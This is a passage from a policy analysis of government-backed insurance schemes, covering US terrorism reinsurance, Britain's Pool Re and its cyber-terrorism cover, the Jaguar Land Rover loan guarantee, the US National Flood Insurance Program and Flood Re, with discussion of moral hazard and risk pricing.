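*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei, 2004) studied share prices around 13 events that led to the act. News that the act was more likely to pass had a mostly negative effect on share prices in the industries most likely to benefit, including banks, builders, property companies, transport and utilities. These shares should have risen if investors had expected the act to solve a serious problem. For property and casualty insurers the act was at best neutral, since it took away their option not to offer terrorism cover.

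The researchers suggested that the act may have discouraged better private solutions, failed to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, and lowered expectations of federal aid after an attack. The last explanation supports Trout's view that governments already act as insurers without a contract. If investors had expected a free rescue, a law that made businesses pay surcharges for federal help would have been bad news. But share prices can move for other reasons around a few political events, and investors may already have expected Congress to act. The study is better evidence that the act was not a large gift to business than that it did harm.

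Take-up suggests that businesses value terrorism cover at the price insurers charge. The share of the broker Marsh's large American clients that bought it rose from 27% in 2003 to around 60% by the end of the decade. The Federal Insurance Office reported some decline in 2026, though a substantial majority of policies still include some terrorism cover. The Office could not tell whether the decline came from general market conditions or customers' decisions. Take-up is weaker evidence about the backstop itself, because lenders often require the cover and some customers receive it at no additional charge.

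### When one company's protection affects another

Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2005), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that moral hazard may be useful because it discourages some protection. If terrorists respond to guards at one building by attacking another, the first owner has moved the risk rather than reduced it. They add that visible precautions can look like giving in to terrorists, which harms the country as a whole.

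Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that terrorists will attack one of two similar towers and cause $100 million of damage. If neither tower has protection, each owner's expected loss is $500,000 a year. The first owner can spend $300,000 a year on barriers that make the terrorists choose the other tower. This leaves the first owner $200,000 a year better off, but doubles the second owner's expected loss to $1 million. The second owner then has a good reason to buy barriers too. Once both have them, the terrorists are as likely to attack each tower as before, and the owners together are wasting $600,000 a year.

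Subsidized insurance can prevent this race, because an owner with cheap, full cover has little reason to start it. The argument holds only if the barriers don't change the total number of attacks or the damage they cause. If they make terrorists give up, or save lives during an attack, the money spent on them is not wasted.

Kunreuther and Heal (2003) describe the opposite problem in *Interdependent Security*. An airline can screen its own passengers' luggage thoroughly and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Better screening at one airline therefore protects the others, but each airline gains less from screening if the others are careless.

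The same thing can happen to two companies with connected networks. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a direct break-in, any break-in spreads to the other, and a company loses $10 million however the malware reaches it. A company can spend $1.8 million to prevent direct break-ins, but not infection from the other company.

| Company's choice | Its expected cost if the other company is secure | Its expected cost if the other company is not secure |
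|---|---|---|
| Buy security | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Do not buy security | $2 million | $3.6 million |

Each company wants to buy security only if the other does. Both can therefore end up without it, at a cost of $3.6 million each, even though each would pay only $1.8 million if both bought it. Cheap insurance with no security conditions makes it more likely that neither will buy. Requiring both to install the protection would solve the problem, and a discount large enough to persuade one of them to go first might also solve it.

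The idea of diversion applies to cyber attacks by attackers who must choose among targets, such as ransomware gangs with limited staff or activists who want publicity. It applies imperfectly even to them, because offline backups reduce the damage without necessarily sending the attackers elsewhere, and some gangs may earn too little to continue if most companies become harder to attack.

Companies' security is interdependent when malware spreads by itself or when an attack reaches many companies through a supplier. The makers of M.E.Doc, the accounting program that carried NotPetya, could have protected thousands of other businesses by securing their own systems. An attacker who can reach all of a program's users at once does not need to choose among them, so protecting one company does not put another at greater risk.

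The attacks most likely to need a backstop are therefore mainly of the interdependent kind. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's argument helps justify subsidized cover against terrorists who pick one landmark over another. It gives much less support to a free backstop for correlated cyber losses, where weaker protection at one company can increase the losses of many others. The Ashburn attack falls between the two. Guards at one data center might lead terrorists to choose another, but better backup arrangements would help the center's customers without endangering anyone else.

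### Reauthorization

Congress created the scheme as a three-year measure and has renewed it four times. It now expires on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it, according to APPA, the trade association for publicly owned utilities. The House bill would move the expiry date to December 2034 (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

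The House bill would also tighten the deadlines for certifying an attack, according to Recamara (2026), in *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*. Insurers would learn sooner whether they will get federal money, but officials could have to decide whether to certify a cyber attack before investigators know who was responsible. The House allowed more flexibility in the timeline at the Treasury's request.

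The Senate passed its own seven-year extension, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on September 28. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reports that the House and Senate bills differ on key thresholds, so Congress still has to agree on one text. Senators had also proposed adding S. 4395 to the annual defense bill. No final agreement appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

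Supporters of renewal point to a brief lapse at the end of 2014, when terrorism cover "effectively became unavailable", according to the Office of Senator Kennedy's *Kennedy, McCormick, bipartisan colleagues introduce bill to extend terrorism risk insurance program*. Congress renewed the scheme in January 2015, so the lapse was too short to show whether private insurers would eventually have replaced it. But the lapse helps explain why the industry wants a new law well before the scheme expires at the end of 2027. Hemenway reports that insurers and their customers are already negotiating policies that run beyond that date.

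## Pool Re and Britain's response to large cyber losses

Pool Re, Britain's state-backed scheme for reinsuring terrorism losses, charges insurers in advance, whereas the American scheme recovers its money after paying claims. Since 2018 Pool Re has covered physical damage that terrorists cause through cyber attacks, but it does not cover erased data or ordinary cyber crime. When a cyber attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government had no insurance scheme that applied, so it guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan.

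### How Pool Re began and who pays

In the early 1990s the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed targets in mainland Britain. By 1993 the losses were so large that businesses in major cities could no longer get building insurance, according to Pool Re's latest annual report (2026). That year the insurance industry and the government created Pool Re, a mutual owned by the more than 100 insurers that use it.

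Pool Re reinsures commercial property in England, Wales and Scotland against terrorism, as well as the income that businesses lose after an attack. Member insurers must offer terrorism cover to any customer who asks, and pass all eligible terrorism risk to Pool Re. This "cede all" rule prevents adverse selection, because an insurer can't keep the safe buildings and hand over only the likely targets. Pool Re pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism.

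At the end of March 2026, Pool Re had £13.1 billion available for claims before it would need the government's guarantee. The layers pay in this order:

| Layer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's own fund | £0.45 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion |
| Past fees that the Treasury holds to Pool Re's credit | £2.37 billion |
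| Treasury guarantee | Unlimited |

If a bombing had caused £5 billion of insured losses and every member had reached its retention, members would have paid £450 million, bond investors £100 million and private reinsurers £2.75 billion. Pool Re's fund would have paid the other £1.7 billion, and taxpayers would have paid nothing.

Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks since 1993 and has never called on the guarantee. The British Treasury certifies small attacks as well as large ones. For example, it certified an attack in March 2026 in which arsonists burned three ambulances at a London synagogue, though Pool Re recorded no claims that year.

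### What the Treasury charges

Pool Re pays the Treasury half of the premiums it collects and a quarter of its surplus. In the year to March 2026 those payments came to £233.1 million, and private reinsurance cost another £52.2 million. Together they exceeded the £266.7 million that members paid in premiums, so Pool Re made a surplus only because its investments earned £493.5 million. It also returned £86.4 million to members as a dividend.

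The Treasury has received £2.37 billion in fees since 2001 and paid no claims. But if a disaster used up Pool Re's other resources, this money would go towards claims before the guarantee was used, which makes the fee partly a deposit. The annual report describes the guarantee as a loan facility, so Pool Re would presumably have to repay anything it drew.

Pool Re pays the government for taking on this risk, but the fee is a fixed share of premiums and surplus, so it doesn't depend directly on how likely the Treasury is to have to pay. A year of good investment returns raises the fee even if the threat of terrorism has not changed.

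### The new contract for members

Until April 2025, members paid Pool Re for each policy they passed on, at set rates that varied by location. Each member now buys one annual contract for its whole portfolio, which Pool Re prices with a model of terrorism risk. Members can also choose a higher retention in return for a lower premium. Many have done so, and total retentions rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million a year later.

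A member's minimum retention depends mainly on its share of Pool Re's premiums. If members' combined retention is £450 million, an insurer that pays 2% of the premiums must bear at least £9 million of losses itself. This avoids a weakness of the American scheme, which gives the most help to insurers that concentrate on one dangerous risk.

Each member now has two retentions, one for conventional attacks and one for nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The scheme guide from Pool Re (2024) gives the example of an insurer with retentions of £7.5 million for conventional attacks and £5 million for the other kind. If a bomb costs the insurer £14.6 million, it pays £7.5 million and Pool Re pays £7.1 million. If it has losses from both kinds of attack in one year, it pays no more than £7.5 million in total.

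Unlike an American insurer, the insurer in these examples pays no coinsurance. It therefore has a reason to reduce customers' losses above its retention only if Pool Re lowers its premium when they protect themselves. The new pricing model could do this. Pool Re says it now scores sites by terrorists' intent and capability rather than by property value alone, but it does not appear to publish how much a customer's own precautions reduce the price.

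### The 2018 extension to cyber terrorism

Pool Re originally covered only fire and explosion. In 2002 it widened its cover to almost any cause of damage but excluded cyber attacks. Its chief executive told Intelligent Insurer (2017) that such exclusions were common at the time because of the millennium bug. Pool Re later commissioned a University of Cambridge study, which found that terrorists could cause physical damage remotely. From April 2018 it extended its cover to such damage and the business interruption that follows directly from it, according to Insurance Journal's *Pool Re to Include Physical Damage from Cyber Terrorism, Effective April 2018* (2017).

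According to slides from Cambridge Judge Business School (2018), no known case of cyber terrorism had fitted the definition, and there was little sign that terrorist groups were investing in the ability to carry out such an attack. The government was therefore backing this cover before a disaster had driven insurers out of the market, whereas after the IRA bombings and September 11 state backing came only once insurers had withdrawn.

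The conditions are strict. In a February 2024 draft of the new contract, Pool Re (2024) covers losses from hacking or malware only if:

- the attack is an act of terrorism, committed in connection with an organisation that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force or violence;
- it causes a fire, explosion, flood or collision, or damages buildings, plant or machinery other than computers;
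- the attackers are not part of a government or acting for one.

Suppose a terrorist group breaks into the control system of a British chemical plant, disables the cooling and causes an explosion. Repairs cost £40 million, the plant loses £15 million of income, and recreating erased records costs £1 million. The Treasury certifies the attack. If the plant's insurer has a £5 million retention for cyber attacks, Pool Re pays the insurer £50 million. It pays nothing for the records, because the contract does not treat data as property.

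The same group then wipes the computers of 1,000 British companies, costing each £500,000. The total loss is £500 million, about nine times the loss at the plant. Even if the Treasury certifies this attack too, Pool Re pays nothing, because the attack causes no fire or flood and damages nothing but computers. The companies have to rely on their cyber insurance, if they have any. Pool Re therefore covers the wrong kind of cyber attack if the goal is to protect insurers from correlated losses.

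Pool Re's members can also reinsure income that businesses lose without physical damage, for example when police close a street after an attack. Pool Re added this option in 2019, after the 2017 attack at London Bridge exposed a gap in cover. But the cyber extension does not apply to this option.

Pool Re would also not pay if hackers working for a foreign state had caused the explosion at the plant, so attribution would matter as it does under the Lloyd's clauses. The draft requires the insurer to prove that the physical damage meets the conditions, but does not require it to prove that no state was involved. Pool Re might therefore have to prove that a state was involved.

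NotPetya would not have qualified for Pool Re cover, because it destroyed data rather than machinery and because Britain blamed the Russian military for it. Being aimed at Ukraine would not necessarily have disqualified it, since the British definition of terrorism, unlike the American one, covers attempts to influence any government.

### Discounts for security

Pool Re has offered premium discounts for security measures for years. Insurance Post's *Pool Re to encourage non-members to offer mitigation credit* describes an early discount of 2.5% under a government counter-terrorism programme. In 2018 Pool Re launched the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool (VSAT), a free online questionnaire that compares a firm's security with official advice. Like cyber insurers' questionnaires, it relies on firms' own answers. Insurance Journal reported that firms with effective measures could get 5% off.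 The discount later rose to 7.5%, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*, and a leaflet from Pool Re (2022) offered 10%.

Pool Re's low prices make terrorism cover affordable, but they also make even a 10% discount a small reward for precautions. In 2025–26 Pool Re collected £266.7 million for reinsuring £2.3 trillion of property and income, or about £116 for every £1 million. At that average rate, it would collect about £5,800 a year for a firm with £50 million of property, the minimum for using VSAT when the discount was 7.5%. A 10% discount would be worth £580. A firm in central London would probably pay more, and the insurer would add its own charges, but the saving would still not pay for a security guard.

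Pool Re reported that use of VSAT had grown by 40% by March 2024, but its latest annual report doesn't give the number of users, and its lists of progress for the following two years don't mention the tool. The discount may have ended with the change to the new contract, because the scheme guide's table lists discounts only for policies with reduced limits, not for security. There appears to be no published figure for how many firms received the discount, and no evidence that it led any of them to improve their security or suffer smaller losses. An effect on losses would be almost impossible to measure, since there have been only 13 certified attacks in 33 years.

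Pool Re also helps firms directly through its consultancy, which completed six risk-management projects for large policyholders in 2025–26. It has committed about £128 million, or 1.7% of its fund, to venture capital funds that invest in national security technology. Its chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, expects that underwriters could use security ratings based on Martyn's Law, a 2025 act that will require many public venues to prepare for attacks. The ratings would give insurers an outside check, but no such ratings exist yet.

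Pool Re's newest incentive rewards insurers for selling cover rather than customers for protecting themselves. Since April 2026, insurers have paid Pool Re less if they include terrorism cover as standard in policies for small and medium-sized businesses, about 95% of which have none. An unlimited guarantee has therefore not been enough to make small firms buy insurance. Low take-up among small firms is also the main gap in the cyber market.

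### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

A ransomware attack on August 31, 2025 halted JLR's production worldwide for weeks. MSCI's *JLR Attack Reveals Auto Industry Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimated that the company had lost hundreds of millions of dollars of output by early October. OODA Loop's *Cyberattack on JLR Prompts £1.5 Billion UK Government Intervention* reports that JLR employs 34,000 people, supports 120,000 jobs at its suppliers, and had failed to secure cyber insurance before the attack.

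The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies large cyber events for insurers, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers and dealers whose own computers were working normally.

On September 28 the government announced that UK Export Finance, its export credit agency, would guarantee a £1.5 billion commercial bank loan to JLR, repayable over five years. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack on JLR Prompts £1.5 Billion UK Government Intervention* reports that the government wanted to "give certainty to" JLR's supply chain. A supplier that sells most of its parts to JLR might not survive several weeks without orders, and JLR would then be unable to restart production.

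Under a loan guarantee, taxpayers pay only if the borrower defaults, so the government did not give JLR £1.5 billion. If the guarantee lowered JLR's interest rate by two percentage points, and JLR repaid £300 million at the end of each year, JLR would save £90 million over the five years, before any fee for the guarantee. JLR still had to bear the cost of the attack. In this respect the rescue resembles Jaffee and Russell's emergency loans, though those would have been at market rates.

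### Unplanned rescue and priced insurance

The rescue may cost taxpayers little, but it could change how other companies behave. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warned in the Financial Times' *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025) that firms might decide they didn't need cyber insurance or better security. Others feared that criminals who expected the government to step in would pick British companies with weak defences. In March 2026 Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, questioned whether the government should have given the guarantee at all, according to CSO Online's *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity insurers of last resort?* (2026).

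A scheme that charges for cover has two advantages over a rescue of this kind. Firms contribute before the attack, and the government can set conditions while it can still refuse. After the attack on JLR, every week of negotiation would have put more suppliers at risk, so the government was in a poor position to demand anything. Rescue also favours firms that are too important to fail. Unlike a company with fifty employees, a large manufacturer now has some reason to expect a loan guarantee, and its security matters to far more people.

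*Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack shows that governments must provide post-incident support*, by Nurse, Johansmeyer and Mott (2025), argues that cautious government help can protect employees and reduce the long-term cost of lost jobs, investment and confidence, provided it does not encourage companies to take too much risk. This argument is strongest for the suppliers. They had no control over JLR's security, so helping them gives them little reason to neglect their own. The government could have lent to suppliers directly and left JLR to find its own money, but it would have had to identify and assess thousands of firms within weeks.

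A scheme like Pool Re would not have removed the need to rescue JLR. Pool Re pays insurers, so an uninsured company gets nothing from it. Even if JLR had been insured, it might have had only about $90 million of cyber cover, which is the average for European corporations by Swiss Re's figures, and insurers could have paid that without state help. A scheme that charged for cover would improve incentives in a case like JLR's only if it led large firms to buy much more insurance, or if the government could credibly refuse to rescue firms that had bought none.

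The suppliers' losses are a better argument for a backstop. If all of them had insurance against a shutdown at a major customer, one attack would produce thousands of claims at once. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks a British "Cyber Re" may need to include such cover.

### Proposals for a British cyber scheme

In a July 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, before the attack on JLR, Pool Re (2025) proposed extending its model to cyber risk, critical infrastructure and other systemic threats. That November, the Business and Trade Committee urged the government to consider expanding schemes such as Pool Re, particularly for cyber. Wells (2025), in *MPs urge expansion of government reinsurance schemes as cyber threats rise*, quotes the committee's argument that the line between terrorism and hostile state activity is "now very blurred", while insurers increasingly exclude state-backed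 attacks.

The committee's argument supports removing Pool Re's exclusion for attackers who work for a state. That change alone would achieve little, because Pool Re would still cover only physical damage. If the government removed both restrictions, Pool Re could cover a state-backed attack that wiped data, but the Treasury would still have to certify the attack as terrorism. Covering an attack by a criminal gang, like the one on JLR, or an accident like the CrowdStrike outage would require dropping the terrorism test.

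Other proposals would create new schemes. *How the Proposed UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Can Unlock Growth* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, recommends a state-backed pool for catastrophic cyber losses. It also recommends requiring firms to share incident data confidentially and publishing an anonymised version, which could help insurers set prices. The British Insurance Brokers' Association wants a backstop only for the most extreme events, with "very clear triggers", as one of its managers told Insurance Times. That would leave ordinary ransomware claims with private insurers.

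Pool Re has also proposed two state-backed cyber reinsurance programmes, according to Insurance Insider's *Market initially divided over Pool Re parametric state-backed cyber proposal*. A parametric contract pays when a measurement, such as the number of computers affected, reaches an agreed level. It can pay quickly because nobody has to add up claims first, but the payment may be much larger or smaller than the insurer's loss. Insurers disagreed about how useful the programmes would be.

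A new pool would start with no money. If it saved £200 million a year from premiums, it would take 37 years to match Pool Re's £7.4 billion fund, before investment returns and assuming no claims. Until then it would depend heavily on private reinsurance or the Treasury. Sharing Pool Re's fund would avoid the wait but leave less money to pay claims after a bombing.

The government has not taken up any of these ideas. Three weeks after the JLR guarantee, Treasury minister Lucy Rigby wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Pool Re* (2025), that there were no plans to extend Pool Re to further cyber risks. In February 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained in *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026) that the government had fully accepted only four of its 25 recommendations. In April Rigby wrote in another answer, *Cybercrime* (2026), that the government had "no plans to establish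 a mutual or pooled cyber risk scheme at this time". She pointed out that insurers widely offer cyber cover, encouraged businesses to shop around, and promised to keep monitoring the market. Falling prices support her point about ordinary cover, but shopping around helps less with catastrophic losses that most insurers exclude or cap.

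## Flood insurance: the US National Flood Insurance Program and Flood Re

Flood schemes offer far more evidence on how state-backed insurance affects precautions than terrorism schemes do, because the American terrorism scheme has never paid a claim and Pool Re has paid for only 13 attacks. Congress created the US National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) in 1968, and Britain's Flood Re has reinsured homes since 2016. Researchers have found little sign that households with flood insurance prepare less for floods. But the NFIP charged too little for the risk. It is now $22.5 billion in debt, and its low prices probably encouraged building in places that flood.

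### Federal insurance in exchange for building rules

American home insurance normally excludes floods, which damage many houses in one area at once. In 1968 Congress concluded that private insurers alone could not profitably offer flood cover on reasonable terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Federal spending on flood relief was also rising, and Congress wanted people at risk to pay something beforehand.

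The NFIP insures property owners directly rather than reinsuring private insurers. Private companies sell most of the policies and handle the claims, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, bears the losses. Homeowners can insure a house for up to $250,000 and its contents for up to $100,000. NFIP policies don't pay for a hotel during repairs or for a business's lost income.

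Congress tied federal flood insurance to building rules. Residents can buy the insurance only if their town or county joins the program, which is voluntary. A community that joins must adopt a federal flood map and require permits for building in the high-risk zone, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. The lowest floor of every new house in that zone must be at least as high as the water in a 1-in-100-year flood. More than 22,000 communities have joined.

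Local governments enforce these rules, but not always well. Reviews for FEMA estimated that 70% to 85% of communities complied, and that only 58% to 70% of buildings fully met the rules. FEMA can suspend a community from the program for failing to enforce the rules, but then even residents who built properly can't buy the insurance.

Owners in high-risk zones must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. GAO's *Flood Insurance*, published in October 2026, estimates that 43% of properties in these zones have cover, compared with 2% elsewhere. The maps of these zones mostly leave out flooding from heavy rain, so about 13 million high-risk properties lie outside them.

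FEMA's Community Rating System gives residents discounts of 5% to 45% on flood insurance when their community exceeds the program's minimum requirements, with larger discounts for communities that do more. This approach suits measures that no household can take by itself, such as better drainage, but a household can't earn a larger discount through its own precautions. It is hard to tell from claims alone how much damage the system prevents, because communities that volunteer for stricter rules may already be more careful than others.

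### Discounts for older houses

Congress let owners pay less than the full price for flood insurance if their house was built before the community had a flood map. Otherwise, many of them would have bought no insurance and depended entirely on disaster relief. About 15% of policies still had this discount in October 2023.

Congress has struggled to remove the discount. A 2012 law ended it immediately for people who had just bought an older house and was to phase it out over five years for many others. In 2014 Congress restored it for the recent buyers and capped premium increases for most main homes at 18% a year.

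The program also keeps insuring houses that flood repeatedly. FEMA places a house in its worst category if the owner has made at least four claims of more than $5,000 each, totaling over $20,000, or at least two claims that together exceed the value of the house. The program must still offer to cover these houses, because FEMA can refuse a building only if a state or community has declared that the building breaks the flood rules.

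FEMA can put pressure on these owners by raising their premiums by 25% a year. An owner who refuses an offer of help to protect or relocate the house also immediately loses any discount based on its age. A private insurer could instead decline to renew the policy.

### A debt that policyholders owe

For most of its history the program borrowed small sums from the Treasury and repaid them. Its largest debt before 2005 was $917 million. After Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, it borrowed $16.6 billion in a single fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). In September 2017 it reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.4 billion. The next month Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt so that the program could pay claims from that year's hurricanes.

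The program owes $22.5 billion. Since 2005 it has repaid $2.8 billion of what it borrowed and paid $6.2 billion in interest. Interest now costs about $619 million a year, or 13% of what the program collects from policyholders.

Only policyholders are responsible for this debt, which comes to nearly $5,000 for each of the 4.55 million policies. If FEMA raised premiums enough to repay it, some customers would leave and each remaining customer would owe more. The American terrorism scheme avoids most of this problem because its surcharges would also fall on businesses without terrorism cover.

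Reinsurance has helped only a little. FEMA made its first large purchase in 2017, buying $1.04 billion of cover. Claims from Hurricane Harvey that summer exceeded $9 billion, so the reinsurers paid the full $1.04 billion and the program still had to fund most of the claims.

Congress has not agreed on a lasting reform and has passed 36 short-term extensions of the program since September 2017, the latest of which expires on December 12, 2026 (Hemenway 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*). During the 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025, the program could not sell or renew policies, and its borrowing limit fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. A large hurricane in those weeks could have left it unable to pay claims.

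### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA used to set prices mainly by flood zone and the elevation of the house, so the owners of two houses with different risks could pay the same. Under Risk Rating 2.0, it now estimates each property's risk with three private catastrophe models and accounts for rebuilding costs. New customers have paid the full price since October 2021. Existing customers began moving to the new system in April 2022, but the 18% limit on annual increases still protects most of them.

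Premiums rose for about 66% of policies in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). At the end of 2022 the median policy cost $689, against a full price of $1,288, according to GAO figures quoted in *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* by Neptune Flood, a private flood insurer that competes with the program. At 18% a year, the median policy would reach its full price after four increases. GAO estimated that 95% of policies might not reach full price until 2037.

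The limit also delays the savings from protecting a house. Suppose the owner of that median policy makes improvements that reduce the full price from $1,288 to $900. At the first renewal the premium rises to $813, as it would have without the work. At the second it rises to $900 instead of $959, a saving of $59. The owner doesn't save the whole $388 a year until the fourth renewal.

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, measured how customers responded. They grouped zip codes by how much premiums would eventually rise, then compared each group with the zip codes where the increase would be 8% or less. They also adjusted for changes that affected a whole county, such as a recent flood. By October 2024 the number of policies had changed as follows, relative to the comparison group:

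| Eventual increase in the median premium | New policies | Existing policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34% to 94% | −24% | −9% |
| More than 94% | −39% | −13% |

Where prices rose most, new policies fell by 60% in the lowest-income zip codes and by 32% in the highest-income ones. Some customers may have switched to private insurers, but not enough to explain the decline. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the program lost 224,000 residential policies, while private insurers gained only 75,000.

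Higher prices could still reduce flood damage if people protected their homes or moved. Gourevitch and colleagues report no evidence that households who dropped their insurance after earlier price increases spent the savings on protection. About a third of the cancellations followed the sale of a house, but the house was still in the flood zone and the new owners were less likely to be insured. The reform has reduced the number of people with insurance, and nobody has yet shown that it has made homes safer. A benefit might take decades to appear, because it would come mainly from where and how people build new houses.

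The reform has also met political resistance. In a February 2026 letter to FEMA, U.S. senators complained that premiums had risen in every state and that steep increases threatened the program's long-term future. In May a presidential council recommended gradually moving policies to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service warned that insurers might take the profitable, low-risk policies and leave the program with the houses at highest risk. A year earlier, an insurance industry lobbyist had told senators that the private market "just wouldn't be able to do it" because federal prices were so far below private ones.

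### Whether insured households prepare less

Moral hazard would mean that people with flood insurance take fewer precautions. In *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) tested for this using four statistical models and surveys of households in Germany and the United States, and found no moral hazard. Wharton's summary of this work, *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017), suggests that this is because people who bought flood insurance tended to value being well prepared and wanted peace of mind.

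That explanation also means such surveys can miss moral hazard. If careful people both buy insurance and protect their homes, insured households can look better prepared than others even if insurance has made each of them slightly less careful. Hudson and Berghäuser (2023) reduced this problem in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data* by following the same German households over time, and again found no sign of moral hazard overall.

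The results are consistent with Marsh's and Ning's studies of cyber insurance, which did not find that firms became less secure after buying it. But homeowners have reasons to be careful that a company may lack. A flood can endanger a family and destroy things that money can't replace. Federal flood insurance also doesn't cover a hotel stay, whereas a cyber policy may pay for investigators, lawyers, data recovery and lost income.

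The largest study of American flood insurance, Wagner's *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (2022), examines who buys it and what they cost to insure. It links houses, policies and claims in 20 coastal states from 2001 to 2017. After the laws of 2012 and 2014, premiums rose for older houses in high-risk zones but not for newer ones that had to meet the height rule. Wagner compared the two groups before and after these increases to separate the effect of price from the effect of the house.

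Houses that had to meet the height rule cost 31% less to insure, and almost 40% less in the most catastrophic floods. Their owners were 25% less likely to buy insurance at the same price, so the program attracted the riskier houses. This adverse selection came from a feature that FEMA could observe but had not priced correctly. Wagner found no evidence that owners knew anything about their risk that FEMA could not observe.

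Fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones had flood insurance, although premiums averaged only two-thirds of expected claims. Homeowners who dislike risk should buy insurance at that price. Wagner thinks the most likely explanation is that many underestimate their flood risk, and cites a survey in which about 40% of residents of these zones were not at all worried about a flood in the next ten years. If homeowners ignore a discount this large, a smaller discount for taking precautions may not change their behavior much either.

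### Building rules and building in flood plains

The height rule seems to have done more than prices to reduce damage. Wagner estimates that raising a house cuts expected claims by $2.64 a year for every $1,000 of insurance, or $660 for a house insured for $250,000. Raising a house during construction costs about $5,000, so it would pay for itself in less than eight years, before interest. Raising an existing house costs $15,000 to $150,000 and would take at least 23 years to pay for itself. Few owners do it, and even a fully risk-based premium would often not make it worthwhile.

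Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, digitized Florida's first flood maps, from the 1970s and 1980s, and compared land just inside the high-risk zone with land just outside it. The maps were so imprecise that the real danger should have been about the same on both sides of the line. There is now 9% less development just inside the line. That figure reflects everything that changes at the boundary, including the building rules, higher premiums and the duty to insure.

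They then used a model of the housing market to estimate that the rules reduced expected flood damage to new development across the whole zone by 60%. Three-quarters of the reduction came from raising houses and one-quarter from building them elsewhere.

The rules are also expensive. Ostriker and Russo estimate that raising a house adds 25% to the cost of building it, much more than $5,000. They conclude that the rules achieve at best a tenth of the possible net benefit, because every house in the zone must meet the same standard. Raising a house in the safer parts of the zone costs more than the damage it prevents, and people still build too much in the most dangerous parts. They would prefer a charge that varies with the risk to each house, much as premiums do under Risk Rating 2.0.

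This study measures the effect of the rules, not of the whole program. Without federal insurance, lenders and buyers might have avoided some of this land. Gourevitch and colleagues cite three studies for the view that premiums below cost encouraged too much building in dangerous areas and too little protection. The program could therefore have made each new house safer while increasing the number of houses in flood plains, and it is unclear which effect was larger.

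### Disaster aid

Some people may not buy flood insurance because they expect government help after a flood. This is hard to measure because aid goes to places that have just flooded, where people also become keener to insure. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) used data from 2000 to 2011 and statistical methods meant to separate the two effects. It found that federal grants to households reduced the amount of insurance people bought.

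An earlier version of the study, using data from Florida, found that when the average grant in a zip code was $1,000 higher, the average resident's cover fell by up to $6,000, according to R Street's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*. That is about 2% of the cover an average federal policy provides today. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that grants for clearing debris and rebuilding public infrastructure had a similar effect, reducing the share of households in a county with flood insurance.

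Aid can also increase insurance take-up if the government requires recipients to buy insurance, as it does for certain federal grants after a flood. *Disasters as learning experiences or disasters as policy opportunities*, a study of hurricanes, found that making household grants available raised the share of people with insurance by 5%, largely because of this requirement. A hurricane increased take-up by only 1.5% when required purchases were excluded.

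Expected aid probably explains only a small part of households' reluctance to buy flood insurance. The average household grant is about $4,500, and Wagner calculates that it would have to be $54,000 to explain people's unwillingness to pay. A large company may reasonably expect much more help, as Jaguar Land Rover's loan guarantee showed, so the prospect of a rescue could discourage the purchase of cyber insurance more than flood insurance.

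### How Flood Re works

Flood Re is a reinsurer for British homes. An insurer sells an ordinary home policy, pays Flood Re a fixed price to take on the flood risk, and recovers the cost of any flood claims from it. Insurers also pay a compulsory levy that raises £160 million a year, according to Flood Re's *Popular FAQs*. Most presumably pass this on to their customers, so households at low risk of flooding help to pay for those at high risk.

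A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that Flood Re covered 346,000 household policies and had helped 650,000 properties since its launch (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The levy therefore comes to about £460 a year per policy.

The fixed price depends on the home's council tax band, which is based on its value. The Flood Hub's *FloodRe and Household Insurance* gives the prices for April 2026, and Flood Re has announced new ones for April 2027:

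| Council tax band in England | Buildings and contents, 2026 | Buildings and contents, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (cheapest homes) | £205 | £177 |
| C | £252 | £261 |
| D | £284 | £313 |
| E | £352 | £412 |
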